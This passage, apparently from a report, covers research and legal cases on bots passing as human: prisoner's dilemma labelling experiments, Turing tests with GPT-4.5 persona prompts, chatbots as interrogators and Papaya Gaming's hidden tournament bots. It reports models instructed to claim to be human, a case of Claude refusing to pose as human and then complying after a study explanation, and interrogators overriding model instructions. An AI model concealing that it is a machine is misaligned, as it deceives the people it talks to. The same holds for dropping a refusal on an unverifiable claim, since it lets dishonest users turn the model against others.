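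Part of the reason may be how S++ learns. Players who thought they faced a bot defected more, so S++ received lower payoffs and its aspiration level fell further than when players thought it was human (t = −14.9). A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The players' distrust could have made the bot a somewhat worse partner and given them less reason to change their minds.

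The same program therefore played under both labels, but its moves could differ. The ten-point gap over 50 rounds combines the players' initial reaction to the label with everything that followed from it. The tests on rounds 2 and 3 isolate that initial reaction better because they compare players whose partners had cooperated equally often.

The researchers also tried an honest alternative, telling another 190 players that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people did better if they treated it like a human. These players behaved essentially like those who had received the bot label alone. One sentence of advice was evidently not enough, though we can infer little from this about how a demonstration or a few practice games might have worked.

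### Who deceived the players

The experimenters wrote the labels, and 340 of the 698 players received a false one. More people were wrongly told that a human was a bot (180) than that a bot was human (160). The bot, S++, could only cooperate or defect, so it had no way to make a claim about itself. It learned from payoffs, not from what the researchers had told its partner.

Publicity for the study presented the bots as the deceivers. Intagliata's podcast transcript, *Bots Outperform Humans if They Impersonate Us*, describes the bots as masquerading as humans, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* says that bots "divulged their true identity", although it also states that the researchers gave out the false information. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, was more exact when he used the phrase "when the machine is reported to be human" in speaking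 to Intagliata.

The experiment also differs from CICERO's league games because it used false labels, whereas Meta said nothing for fear that players would treat a known machine differently. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared players who were told "human" with players who were told "bot", but had no group that was told nothing. Results for such a group could fall anywhere between the two, depending on whether players assume that an unlabelled partner is a person.

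Researchers can leave open whether a partner is human, as a later study did. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people spent 50 rounds describing abstract figures to either a person or GPT-5, and the instructions called both simply a "partner". At the end, the researchers asked participants which kind they thought they had been paired with. This avoided an outright falsehood, but people assigned to GPT-5 still sat through a random delay that imitated the search for a human partner.

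### Language models under different labels

S++ is a specialised program from before the spread of chatbots, so people might react differently to a language model. In the closest repeat of the 2019 design, by Jiang and colleagues, 30 people aged 18 to 29 each played three games of 50 rounds. The researchers introduced the opponents as a human, a rule-based program and a language model, but all three were GPT-4 Turbo. A researcher posed as the human opponent.

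Players cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, compared with 47.7% with the language model (p = 0.029) and 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program (p = 0.026). Afterwards, 60% of players rated the rule-based program as more reliable than the language model, although they had played the same system twice.

This fits the 2019 result, but it is weak support on its own. The difference came mainly from the 15 men, who cooperated in 58.4% of rounds with the supposed human and 42.4% with the supposed rule-based program. The paper also describes the order of the games as random, but in one place refers to the game with the supposed human as the third. If that game always came last, practice could account for some of the difference.

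### Exploiting a machine that people expect to be kind

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect. The label worked this way in the earlier invented example, where players withheld support from anyone unlikely to return it. But people might also expect a machine to cooperate and take advantage of it anyway.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, separated the two by asking players what they expected. They compared 600 people in Japan, who took part in 2021, with 604 from an earlier study in the United States. Each person played a single game with either a human or an AI and knew which it was. The AI cooperated with the same probability as people had in the human games, so the researchers could fairly compare the effects of the two labels without lying to players.

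In the prisoner's dilemma, Americans cooperated with people 49% of the time and with the AI 36% of the time. When asked what they expected, 59% thought a human partner would cooperate and 51% thought the AI would, a smaller gap that could easily be due to chance. In Japan, participants cooperated with people 41% of the time and with the AI 42% of the time.

The team's other game, the trust game, gives clearer evidence of exploitation. The first player can stop at once, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so there is no risk of being let down.

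| Second players who shared after being trusted | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

Fear of being cheated cannot explain the American figures. Americans who had exploited an AI also felt little remorse, rating their guilt at 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

Karpus and colleagues describe the exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, which somewhat overstates their results. Japanese players in the trust game shared less with the AI, by ten points, and the sample was too small to tell whether that was chance. The difference between the countries is well supported in the trust game (p = 0.006), but it was not statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma among players who expected cooperation. The Japanese results date from before ChatGPT's release, and attitudes may have changed since.

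This suggests that the ten-point penalty in the 2019 experiment, whose players all came from the United States and Canada, may not carry over to other countries. It also suggests that the penalty may not simply be distrust, because a player can be confident that a bot will cooperate and still feel free to defect. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a review of this research by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), draws a similar distinction between responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate them. It describes lower cooperation with machines as a recurrent finding, often called the machine penalty.

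Labels may matter less in groups than in pairs. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but partner labels did not. Players in that study received only anonymous feedback on the group as a whole.

### When people can talk to the machine first

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the machine penalty. In British laboratories, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Three groups knew they were playing against GPT-5.2. One of these groups could not chat with it, one could chat before the first round of each game, and one could chat before every round. A fourth group played against other people, with a chat before every round.

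Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. A single conversation at the start raised this to 84%, and further conversations raised it only to 85%. With the same schedule of chats, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, but this gap was borderline significant and had faded by the last three games.

Anwar and Georgalos therefore find no evidence of a machine penalty once people can communicate. But unlike the 2019 experiment, theirs did not isolate the effect of the partner's label. GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so people in the fourth group faced less cooperative partners as well as differently labelled ones. They also had 40 seconds for each chat instead of 120, and took part at a different university. GPT-5.2's reliability could have offset a penalty for being a machine. To rule that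 out, the researchers would have needed a group that played GPT-5.2 while believing it was human.

Players cooperated more with GPT-5.2 even in the first round of each game, before it had made a move, so its play in that game is unlikely to explain the difference. But they had already talked to it by then, and after the first game they also had experience with earlier copies of it.

The group without chat is closer to the conditions of 2019, and people in it did take advantage of a cooperative machine. Anwar and Georgalos estimated that "always defect" was the simple strategy that best described the choices of 40% of that group. With chat, this strategy almost disappeared. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. Starting again with a new copy of the machine may help people revise their approach in a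 way that 50 rounds with one partner does not. However, cooperation between people also tends to grow with experience, and the experiment had no human group without chat for comparison, so it is impossible to tell whether any bias against the machine shrank.

However, Anwar and Georgalos cite three experiments from 2025 in which cooperation fell when participants knew they faced an AI. They also cite work from 2018 in which letting a program send ready-made messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation with people, to about the level of human pairs. Labelling a player as an AI therefore still lowers cooperation in many settings, but messages can apparently make up for much or all of the loss.

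### Could people agree to the concealment?

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might accept bots that pass as human if this gives better results. They think the people who would be deceived must make that choice, since deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. A bot cannot ask for permission at the start of a conversation, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. So people would have to agree in advance on a general policy about when bots may hide that they are machines.

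The researchers compare concealing a machine's identity to blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a screen so that the jury cannot judge them by their sex. But they note that a screen makes hiring fairer to people as well as more efficient, while nobody owes fairness to a bot. Efficiency is therefore the only reason to conceal a machine, and doing so may conflict with respect for the person deceived.

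The 2019 experiment also differs from the jury's case because its players were told that a bot was a person. Agreeing to be told something false is a bigger step than agreeing not to know who the opponent is. The jury can see the screen and knows what it hides, and nobody tells the jurors anything false. The StarCraft players who opted in to anonymous games against AlphaStar had a similar arrangement.

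A public policy of labelling bots as human could also destroy the benefit it was meant to secure, because people who had agreed to it would have reason to doubt the labels. The experiment measured the effect of a false label on people who had no particular reason to doubt it. Of the 330 players whose partner was labelled human, 160 were playing with the bot S++. If they had known this, they would have learned almost nothing from the label.

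It is also uncertain whether the deceived players would gain. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that players who cooperated more also earned more, both with people (r = 0.52) and with bots (r = 0.58). These correlations are encouraging, but they do not show that the false label raised anyone's earnings, since players with cooperative partners would tend both to cooperate and to earn more. S++ also punished defection and rewarded cooperation, whereas a program that waited for its partner's trust and then exploited it would benefit from the same false label at the partner's expense.

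The case for concealment also depends on there being no honest way to get the same result. The researchers give the example of a help desk, where a caller may wait for a human even though a bot could solve the problem sooner. They accept that disclosure may sometimes help, for instance when people want to give negative feedback without embarrassing anyone. Their own one-sentence appeal failed, but others have since had more success with openly identified machines. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against supposed machine partners, and in Anwar and Georgalos's study a chat of up to three minutes was enough.

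## Bots built to pass as people in a shooter and in text games

In the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment, S++ passed for a person because the researchers told players that it was one. Other programs have had to seem human through their own behaviour, in contests where everyone knows that some players are machines. Anyone who joins such a contest agrees to the pretence, so consent is less of an issue than in CICERO's league. Researchers can use these contests to study how a program comes to seem human and how much people contribute to that impression.

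### Human-like play in Unreal Tournament

The BotPrize contest offered money for a bot that people would mistake for a human player in Unreal Tournament 2004, a game in which players try to shoot each other. According to Popular Science's *Artificially Intelligent Gamer Bots Convince Judges They're More Human Than Humans* (2012), each player carried a "judging gun" along with the normal weapons and used it to tag other characters as humans or bots. Judges therefore had to decide in the middle of a fight.

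UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, by the Romanian doctoral student Mihai Polceanu, shared the $7,000 prize in 2012. Both bots had humanness scores of about 52%, while human players averaged 40%. Discover's *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* reports that people took the bots for humans more than half the time. *MirrorBot*, the paper about Polceanu's program, gives the bot's score as 52.2%, the highest in the contest's five years.

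The human average is the stranger result. Judges were wrong about real people more often than if they had tagged characters at random, which would have given everyone a score of about 50%. The winning bots matched the judges' idea of a human player better than the average human did, which is different from playing just like a human. UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012) more modestly describes UT^2 as more human-like than half the humans it competed against.

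The Texas team developed UT^2 partly by simulated evolution, in which a computer tries many variants of a bot, keeps the best and varies them again. A bot that evolves only to eliminate enemies develops perfect aim, which reveals that it is a bot. In TechSpot's *Custom UT2004 bots are more human than real-life players*, the team explains that it made the bot's aim worse at long distances and during rapid movement, then evolved it to play well within those limits.

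UT^2 also replayed recordings of how people had moved through the game, which helped it get stuck less often. If a recording ran out or failed to play properly, the bot chose another, and it used an ordinary route-finding method when it had no recording to use. Kotaku Australia reports that the winners programmed their bots to do things like hold a grudge, chasing an enemy even when this was not the best move. MirrorBot mainly mirrored other players' behaviour. This may have worked because a character that copies someone's movements seems to have noticed them.

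The designers decided what would look human and built it in. According to the Texas team, the evolutionary process rewarded UT^2 for fighting well under human-like limits, so the bot did not need to work out what a judge would believe. Part of the disguise was playing worse than the program could have.

### Guessing in *Human or Not?*

A judge in a text game can ask questions, which makes passing as a person harder. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest established in 1990, offered $100,000 for a program that could fool all four of its human judges. *Human or Not?* (2023) turned the same idea into an online game in which players chatted with a stranger and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. In the game's first month, more than 1.5 million people had over 10 million conversations.

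Players guessed correctly in 68% of games, according to IFLScience's *Human Or Not*. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot. These figures imply that roughly four partners in ten were bots, so players did only a little better than someone who always answered "human", who would have been right about 60% of the time.

The bots ran on several language models, and the developers gave each bot a personality and an aim, partly to keep the game interesting and partly to hide the usual signs of a machine. They instructed one bot, Adam, to persuade the other player that he was their future self. The bots also made typos and used slang, which many people took as signs of a human. Rude language was a more reliable sign, correctly indicating a human 86.7% of the time, because the bots tended to avoid it.

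Some people pretended to be bots. When one of them succeeded, the game recorded a wrong guess about a human, even though the error came from that person's deception rather than the partner's lack of skill at spotting machines. The 73% may therefore understate how well people recognise others who are trying to be recognised as human.

### The three-party Turing test

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports on a public Turing test, originally called the imitation game, run at the University of California San Diego. With the written instructions that worked best, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%.

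The researchers had gradually improved that prompt by studying transcripts and interrogators' verdicts. For the follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they changed it to tell the model that it was a worker on Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. They also gave the model a name, a location and a list of languages it spoke. If the model told an interrogator where it lived, it was repeating a false personal detail that the researchers had supplied.

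In both these tests, an interrogator talked to one witness at a time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) switched to the three-party version, in which the interrogator questions a person and a machine side by side and must say which is the person. This is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare its answers with a real person's. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a replication with longer conversations.

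The main experiment involved 126 psychology students and 158 Prolific workers. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had five minutes and a split screen, and could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. The machines replied after a short delay that depended on message length.

Every language model received a "no-persona" prompt in at least some of its games. This prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also described the game and supplied recent news. The "persona" prompt added an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers had chosen this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models.

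The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. If they could not tell the two apart, the share would be 50%.

| Machine | Prompt | Students | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
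| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 had a persona, interrogators in both groups judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human significantly more often than chance. Meta's LLaMa achieved this only among the Prolific workers. ELIZA's low score shows that interrogators were not simply guessing, which would also have produced results near 50%.

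### What the persona prompt contributed

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate and raised LLaMa's by about half. Even the no-persona prompt told the model to pass as human, so these gains reflect the added directions for how to do it, not the instruction to pretend.

GPT-4.5 could evidently write like a convincing person, but it did not work out from the goal alone what sort of person to be. The people who wrote and tested the prompts had worked that out for it. Bergen made the same distinction in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to "figure out what it would take".

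The gap's existence is more certain than its size. Among Prolific workers, the models without a persona were not significantly below 50%, but GPT-4.5 played only 76 games under those conditions, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 53%. The experiment also used only one persona, and another might have done better or worse.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt does not undermine the models' success, because every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. This is a good defence of the claim that the models can pass as human, but it does not show that models tend to hide what they are. Jones and Bergen expect a model without any prompt to fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. That fits Diep's finding that models with no assigned role almost always acknowledged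 being AI.

Jones told UC San Diego that the test is "a game about lying for the models" and that they seem to be really good at it. They were good at it, but they posed as human because people had instructed them to.

### Did the model win by cheap tricks?

The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* argues that the model passed only because the researchers made it perform worse, telling it to make typos, skip punctuation and be bad at maths. The argument has some force, because Bergen also said that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would, and the BotPrize winners had benefited from imperfect play.

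But Jones and Bergen point out that a machine cannot win this version of the test just by avoiding obvious signs that it is a machine. It also has to seem more human than the actual person on the other half of the screen. That person was at a disadvantage, though, because nobody had given them a tested character to play. The researchers suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

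The interrogators' methods also helped the machines. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, perhaps because models are trained on so much text about love and other feelings. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few tried these approaches, and those who did may have been more skilful anyway.

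People also relied on a mistaken idea of what machines are like. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they chose a witness who did not know something an AI would have known, so a capable model has to hide some knowledge, as well as show some, to pass.

It is unclear whether practice helps people detect bots. In the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at detecting them. People who had encountered CICERO before were also better at identifying it. In the three-party test, neither knowledge of language models nor regular use of chatbots predicted accuracy. The number of games completed did predict it among Prolific workers, but not among students. Interrogators received no feedback after each round, which would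 have made it hard to learn from mistakes.

### Longer conversations and a different measure

The five-minute games were short, with a median of only eight messages. For the replication, Jones and Bergen had 205 Prolific workers talk for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of 150 games, a result on the border of statistical significance. They picked LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

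Even with the extra time, people could not reliably identify the machine. The time may have helped a little, since LLaMa had reached 65% with Prolific workers in the shorter games, but the difference could be chance. GPT-5's lower score is weak evidence about the effect of time because the model had changed as well. The replication had no games without a persona, so it can't show whether a newer model still needs one.

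Machines that look for statistical differences can do better than these interrogators. *ИИ всё ещё не умеет убедительно имитировать человеческое общение* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study of nine openly available models that imitated users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Programs trained to tell the models' replies from people's were 70–80% accurate, even after researchers had adjusted the models to individual users' style. Emotional tone was the most persistent difference. Adjustments that made the replies harder to detect also moved their meaning further from what the real users had written.

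This is consistent with the Turing test results. The models had to reproduce particular people's replies, while GPT-4.5 only had to be a believable stranger. A sorting program can also pick up small regularities that nobody would notice in a chat. The study does suggest that whether a model is "indistinguishable from a person" depends a good deal on who or what is judging, and how.

### Chatbots as interrogators

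Researchers at Université Paris Cité used chatbots as interrogators. Their preprint, *When machines judge humanness*, describes 238 tests in which seven language models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each asked a hidden participant up to ten questions. The participants were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. The study later appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*.

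The interrogators caught a machine in only three of 98 tests. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), a Hungarian news report, all three were among the 49 tests in which the machine had only a brief instruction to act human. The interrogators caught none in the other 49, in which the machine played a detailed character. The Russian business site Инк describes the character as a 21-year-old runner who liked playing jazz trumpet and might make typos. Machines playing this character averaged 39 words per answer, compared with 38 for the volunteers.

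A difference of three catches is too small to show that the character helped. Nearly every machine had passed without it, so there was little room for improvement. In Jones and Bergen's test, by contrast, people correctly chose the human over GPT-4.5 without a persona in 64% of games. Those people knew that exactly one of their two witnesses was a machine and could compare them, whereas the chatbots judged one participant at a time.

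The chatbots did recognise 123 of 140 humans, but mainly because they called almost everyone human. They were right in 126 of the 238 tests, or 53%, and would have reached 59% by answering "human" every time. They even gave the machines a higher average probability of being human (0.88) than they gave the volunteers (0.78). The result is therefore stronger evidence that these chatbots were poor judges than that the disguises were good.

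Rathi, Taylor and colleagues had earlier reported similar results in *GPT-4 is Judged More Human than Humans*. They gave transcripts of Turing tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people who had not taken part. The models and the people both judged less accurately than interrogators who could ask their own questions, and scored below chance overall. Qubit notes that the models in the Paris study date from around spring and summer 2025, so newer ones might judge better.

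Инк also reports that Claude at first refused to pose as a human and agreed after the researchers explained that this was part of a study. The refusal rests on this single press report. It is not in the preprint's abstract, Qubit's account, or *دراسة*, a report by the Syrian news agency SANA that cites the science site Tech Xplore. If the report is accurate, the model was initially unwilling to conceal its identity, but an explanation that a dishonest user could give just as easily was enough to overcome its refusal.

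## Commercial games that matched people with undisclosed bots

The Israeli company Papaya Gaming advertised tournaments of Solitaire Cash and Bubble Cash, two phone games with money prizes, as contests between players of similar skill, but from 2019 until late 2023 it entered bots in many of them. It did not tell the people who paid to enter, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two witnesses was a machine. Papaya's American competitor Skillz sued in 2024. In April 2026 a jury awarded Skillz $420 million for false advertising rather than for the use of bots.

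### Opponents that consisted of a name and a score

In these tournaments, each player pays an entry fee and plays the same deck or layout alone. The app then ranks the scores and awards the prizes. Papaya describes the players as competing "asynchronously", so they need not play at the same time or watch an opponent's moves.

A bot in such a tournament does not have to play. *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (Tushnet, 2026) summarises a July 2026 ruling in which Judge Denise Cote described Papaya's bots as "essentially scores designated by Papaya's algorithms" and "not artificially intelligent players". Papaya gave them usernames and profiles so that they looked like customers. Its customers saw little more of an opponent than a name and a final score, so hiding the bots did not require capable AI. The makers of UT^2, by contrast, had to work on their bot's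 aim and movement because judges watched it fight.

In an earlier opinion in the case, *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd*, Cote (2025) distinguished two kinds of bot. One kind, liquidity bots, filled empty places so that a tournament could finish quickly even when few people were playing. According to dwo.co.il's *Skillz v. Papaya*, a tournament that appeared to have 20 participants could consist of one person and 19 bots.

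Papaya used tailored bots to make a player finish at a particular rank, and in those sessions everyone else in the tournament was a bot. For someone to finish third out of 20, for example, two bots had to score higher than that person and 17 had to score lower. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, say that internal documents showed Papaya placing successful players in "tailored sessions" to make them lose. It gave wins to people who had lost too often and might otherwise have stopped paying to play.

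According to the July ruling, tailored bots played in over 630 million of the 2.6 billion tournaments that Papaya ran from 2021 to 2024, or about a quarter. More than half of the roughly 11 million human players entered at least one tournament designed to make them lose, and more than 7.3 million entered one designed to make them win. Papaya used bots of either kind about 90% of the time in 2021, and in roughly half of its cash tournaments just before it stopped using them.

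### Why the company had a stake in the result

Papaya told customers that it had "no vested interest" in who won. In *Papaya founder fights for the future of his gaming empire*, its chief executive, Oriel Bachar, told Globes that the company takes 15% to 20% of the entry fees as commission and leaves the rest for prizes. Under that arrangement, Papaya's claim would be true if everyone in a tournament were a person.

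In a hypothetical tournament with a single prize, 20 people each pay $1 and the company takes 15%. The winner receives $17 and the company keeps $3, whoever wins. If one person plays against 19 bots, which pay nothing, the company collects only $1. It keeps that dollar if a bot wins, but loses $16 if the person wins the $17 prize.

If the person's chance of winning is p, the company earns an average of 1 − 17p dollars. With a fair chance of 1 in 20, this comes to 15 cents, the same commission it would have earned from each person in a tournament without bots. But the company now gains when its customer loses, and it can set p itself by tailoring the bots.

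Bachar says the bots cost Papaya $40 million, because people won prize money from opponents that had not paid to enter. The company made a similar argument in court. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't support the claim that Papaya had no interest in the result, since a company that loses money whenever a person beats a bot has an interest in who wins. Papaya may still have gained overall by letting some people win. The July ruling describes engineered wins as a way to motivate players on a losing streak to enter more tournaments, and quick results as a way to make another entry more likely.

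The bots also inflated the advertised prizes, since Papaya kept any prize a bot won. Papaya claimed that its tournaments had awarded $6.7 billion, but it paid customers only about $2 billion. Skillz's lawyer said at trial that the other $4.7 billion had gone to bots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Seeks $700 Million at Trial For Papaya’s Gaming Bots* (2026).

### What Papaya told customers who asked

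Cote found that when suspicious customers asked whether their opponents were human, Papaya assured them over 200 times between 2021 and 2023 that "we do not use bots". One customer asked whether computers sometimes took part. Papaya replied that it used neither bots nor computer players, and that controlling tournaments manually would be unfair to other players.

The company told its customer service staff to refer complaints about bots or AI to management. It removed posts about bots from its Facebook group and closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions. A co-founder said one of the players "smells like trouble". Executives also had the bots changed to seem more human, so that fewer people would notice them. One employee accepted the need for bots but wanted them to win by margins "smaller and less obvious to our players".

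Papaya's staff made the false statements and its designers supplied the bots' profiles, but the bots themselves never said they were people. CICERO, by contrast, wrote the message about its girlfriend itself. Meta later told CICERO's opponents that they had been playing against an AI, whereas Papaya's customers were given a false answer when they asked directly about bots, while they were still paying entry fees.

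The witness who testified for Papaya called the denials "an unfortunate mistake" by an outside customer support firm. That might explain some of the wording, but not the changes to the bots, which Papaya's own executives made. The executives declined to answer questions before the trial, invoking their constitutional right to remain silent, though Bachar now complains to Globes that "we weren't allowed to testify".

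### How much the bots mattered to players

To win, Skillz had to show that the advertisements gave people a false impression and that this was likely to affect what they bought. It relied partly on two surveys by the economist Andreas Groehn.

In the first survey, 400 people who had played at least one of four such games watched an advertisement for Solitaire Cash, and 45.8% of them thought the game had only human players. After reading a description assembled from Papaya's public statements, 60% thought so. Papaya objected that the survey had no control group. Cote saw no useful control that Papaya could have proposed, but a neutral description would have helped to show how many people already assume that their opponents are human. Without that comparison, the survey shows that many people believed the game had only human players, but it doesn't show how much Papaya's wording contributed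 to that belief.

In the second survey, Groehn asked 500 people what they would do if they learned that some of their supposedly human opponents in cash games were bots. He asked half whether they would continue and the other half whether they would stop. For comparison, he also asked about having to wait an hour for the result.

| What the player learns | Unlikely to continue | Likely to stop |
|---|---|---|
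| Some opponents were bots | 51.2% | 66.8% |
| The result takes an hour | 40.8% | 54.8% |

The bots put off only 10 to 12 percentage points more people than the wait did, so the first row alone exaggerates the bots' effect. The difference still matters because liquidity bots were meant to spare players a wait, and this evidence suggests that people would rather wait an hour than play against hidden bots.

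Papaya argued that the survey measured how people react to learning they were deceived, not whether they mind playing against bots. The objection is reasonable because the question described opponents whom players had believed to be human. The survey could have separated the two reactions by including another group who were told in advance that some opponents were bots.

### What the court decided

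Papaya's main defence was that it had never advertised its games as free of bots. In 2024, according to another commentary on Mondaq, the court agreed that Skillz had not identified any expressly false statement. It still let the case continue, because words such as "players" and "individuals" could imply human opponents. In her 2025 opinion, Cote went further and held that a jury could find the advertisements literally false. The test was how a reasonable customer would understand them, and a company can state something false by necessary implication without using the exact words.

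In April 2026 the jury found Papaya liable under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets companies sue competitors for false advertising, and under New York's law against deceptive practices. The $420 million was compensation for Skillz's losses. The jury also gave the judge advisory figures for disgorgement, which means making a company give up what it gained through wrongdoing. It put Papaya's unjust profits at $719 million and its savings on attracting customers at $652 million.

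On 27 July, Cote rejected Papaya's challenges to the verdict and ordered it to pay the $719 million, which replaces the $420 million. Legal fees of about $10 million bring the total to roughly $730 million.

Jim Bergman, an economist working for Skillz, reached the $719 million figure by comparing what the two companies spent to gain customers. At what he considered similar stages of growth, Skillz spent 2.10 times as much as Papaya to gain each paying user. He therefore divided Papaya's yearly growth rates by 2.10 to estimate how it would have grown without bots, then calculated the difference in profit. This method attributes the whole difference in spending to bots. Papaya objected that a better app, its social media strategy or its loyalty programmes might explain some of it. Cote answered that Papaya had not identified any factor that would materially change the result, and left Papaya's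 remaining objections for its lawyers to argue before the jury.

The court did not hold that using bots was unlawful in itself. Two days after the main ruling, Cote refused to ban Papaya from using them, because the case had been about false advertising. She also refused to make Papaya show users a notice about its past conduct, partly because the bots had been gone for more than two years. The lawyers on Mondaq similarly regard a bot as just another opponent if it plays consistently and a better player can beat it. But they say that if the operator varies the bots to produce a chosen winner, the game looks more like one of chance, and charging people to enter may break gambling law, a question the trial did not settle.

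Papaya could hardly have disclosed its bots and kept the same business. Cote thought that disclosure might have exposed it to gambling regulation and led app stores and payment companies to cut off its access. Papaya had given these companies certifications that its games would probably not count as gambling, without mentioning the bots.

### Papaya's defence and the appeal

Bachar says bots are standard in the games industry and that no law forbids them. He compares Papaya to a market maker on a stock exchange, a firm that is always ready to buy or sell so that others can trade. The comparison partly fits liquidity bots, although investors generally know that market makers exist. It does not fit tailored bots, whose purpose was to determine a customer's result. Bachar's claim that the bots had the "single function" of matching players therefore conflicts with what Papaya conceded in court.

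Papaya has filed a notice of appeal but has not posted a bond to secure the judgment, according to Firy's *U.S. Federal Court Orders Papaya Gaming to Stop Moving Assets* (2026), a press release from Skillz's parent company. In October a bankruptcy court in Delaware restricted payments from Papaya's American accounts. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reports that the court found Papaya had moved more than $70 million to Israel in the months before the trial without telling the New York court. In Tel Aviv, Papaya has proposed repaying the debt from future profits. Skillz opposes the plan. Globes reported from a November hearing that the Israeli judge attached great importance to keeping Papaya running and told Skillz to offer a concrete alternative.

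Two related disputes provide little evidence about bots. Papaya filed counterclaims accusing Skillz of false advertising, including about how Skillz keeps bots off its own platform. Papaya lost in November 2025 because it had not shown that Skillz's statements harmed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya’s Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025). Skillz had earlier won $42.9 million from another competitor, AviaGames, but for patent infringement, so that judgment does not establish that AviaGames deceived players about bots.

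### Weak bots for beginners in PUBG

Hidden bots can also make a game easier to learn. In PUBG: Battlegrounds, dozens of players land on a large map, collect weapons and fight until one person or team is left. The game came out in 2017, so a newcomer soon meets people with hundreds or thousands of hours of practice and may die within minutes. In 2020, its developer began adding computer-controlled opponents to some ordinary matches, but not to ranked ones. The number of bots depended on the player's skill and on how many people were available.

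The developer deliberately made these bots slightly worse than the average human player, which gave beginners a better chance of winning a fight. The bots collected equipment, crossed the map and fought. A 2026 study described by the Polish technology site CHIP found that after the bots were introduced, the players it studied spent about 50% more time in the game and played 28% more matches with friends. The increase in matches with friends was largest among beginners and people who had mostly teamed up with strangers.

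The researchers suggest two reasons: a beginner who wins a few fights feels more capable, and someone who feels capable worries less about being a burden to friends. If so, bots had the unexpected effect of leading people to play more with other people.

CHIP does not mention a comparison group, which is essential here because the bots arrived in 2020, when lockdowns kept many people at home and probably increased both playing time and matches with friends. Comparing players who met many bots with similar players who met few would give stronger evidence. These figures also don't show that the concealment produced the effect. CHIP's writer thinks that beating an opponent with "BOT" above its head would probably be less satisfying, which is plausible, but labelled bots would also have let beginners survive longer and practise more. A test of whether concealment mattered would use the same bots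 for everyone and label them for only some players.

PUBG's players knew that some matches contained bots, but not which opponents were bots. Those who wanted only human opponents could play ranked matches. AlphaStar's opponents had a similar notice and could decline to take part. Papaya's customers had no such choice, because the company denied using bots.

The two games also used their bots differently. In PUBG, a weak bot can still win, and the player's own decisions affect what happens. In a tailored session, Papaya fixed the player's rank whatever the player did. A PUBG player who credits a victory entirely to skill may be mistaken about why it was so easy, but the result was not predetermined and the player had not paid an entry fee for the match. Both companies had a commercial reason to let people win, since people who keep losing tend to leave.

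### Whether disclosure laws cover a silent opponent

False advertising law applied to Papaya because the company had described its games misleadingly. Other laws deal directly with machines that people might mistake for humans. Park and colleagues have proposed more of these "bot-or-not" laws, which a later section discusses.

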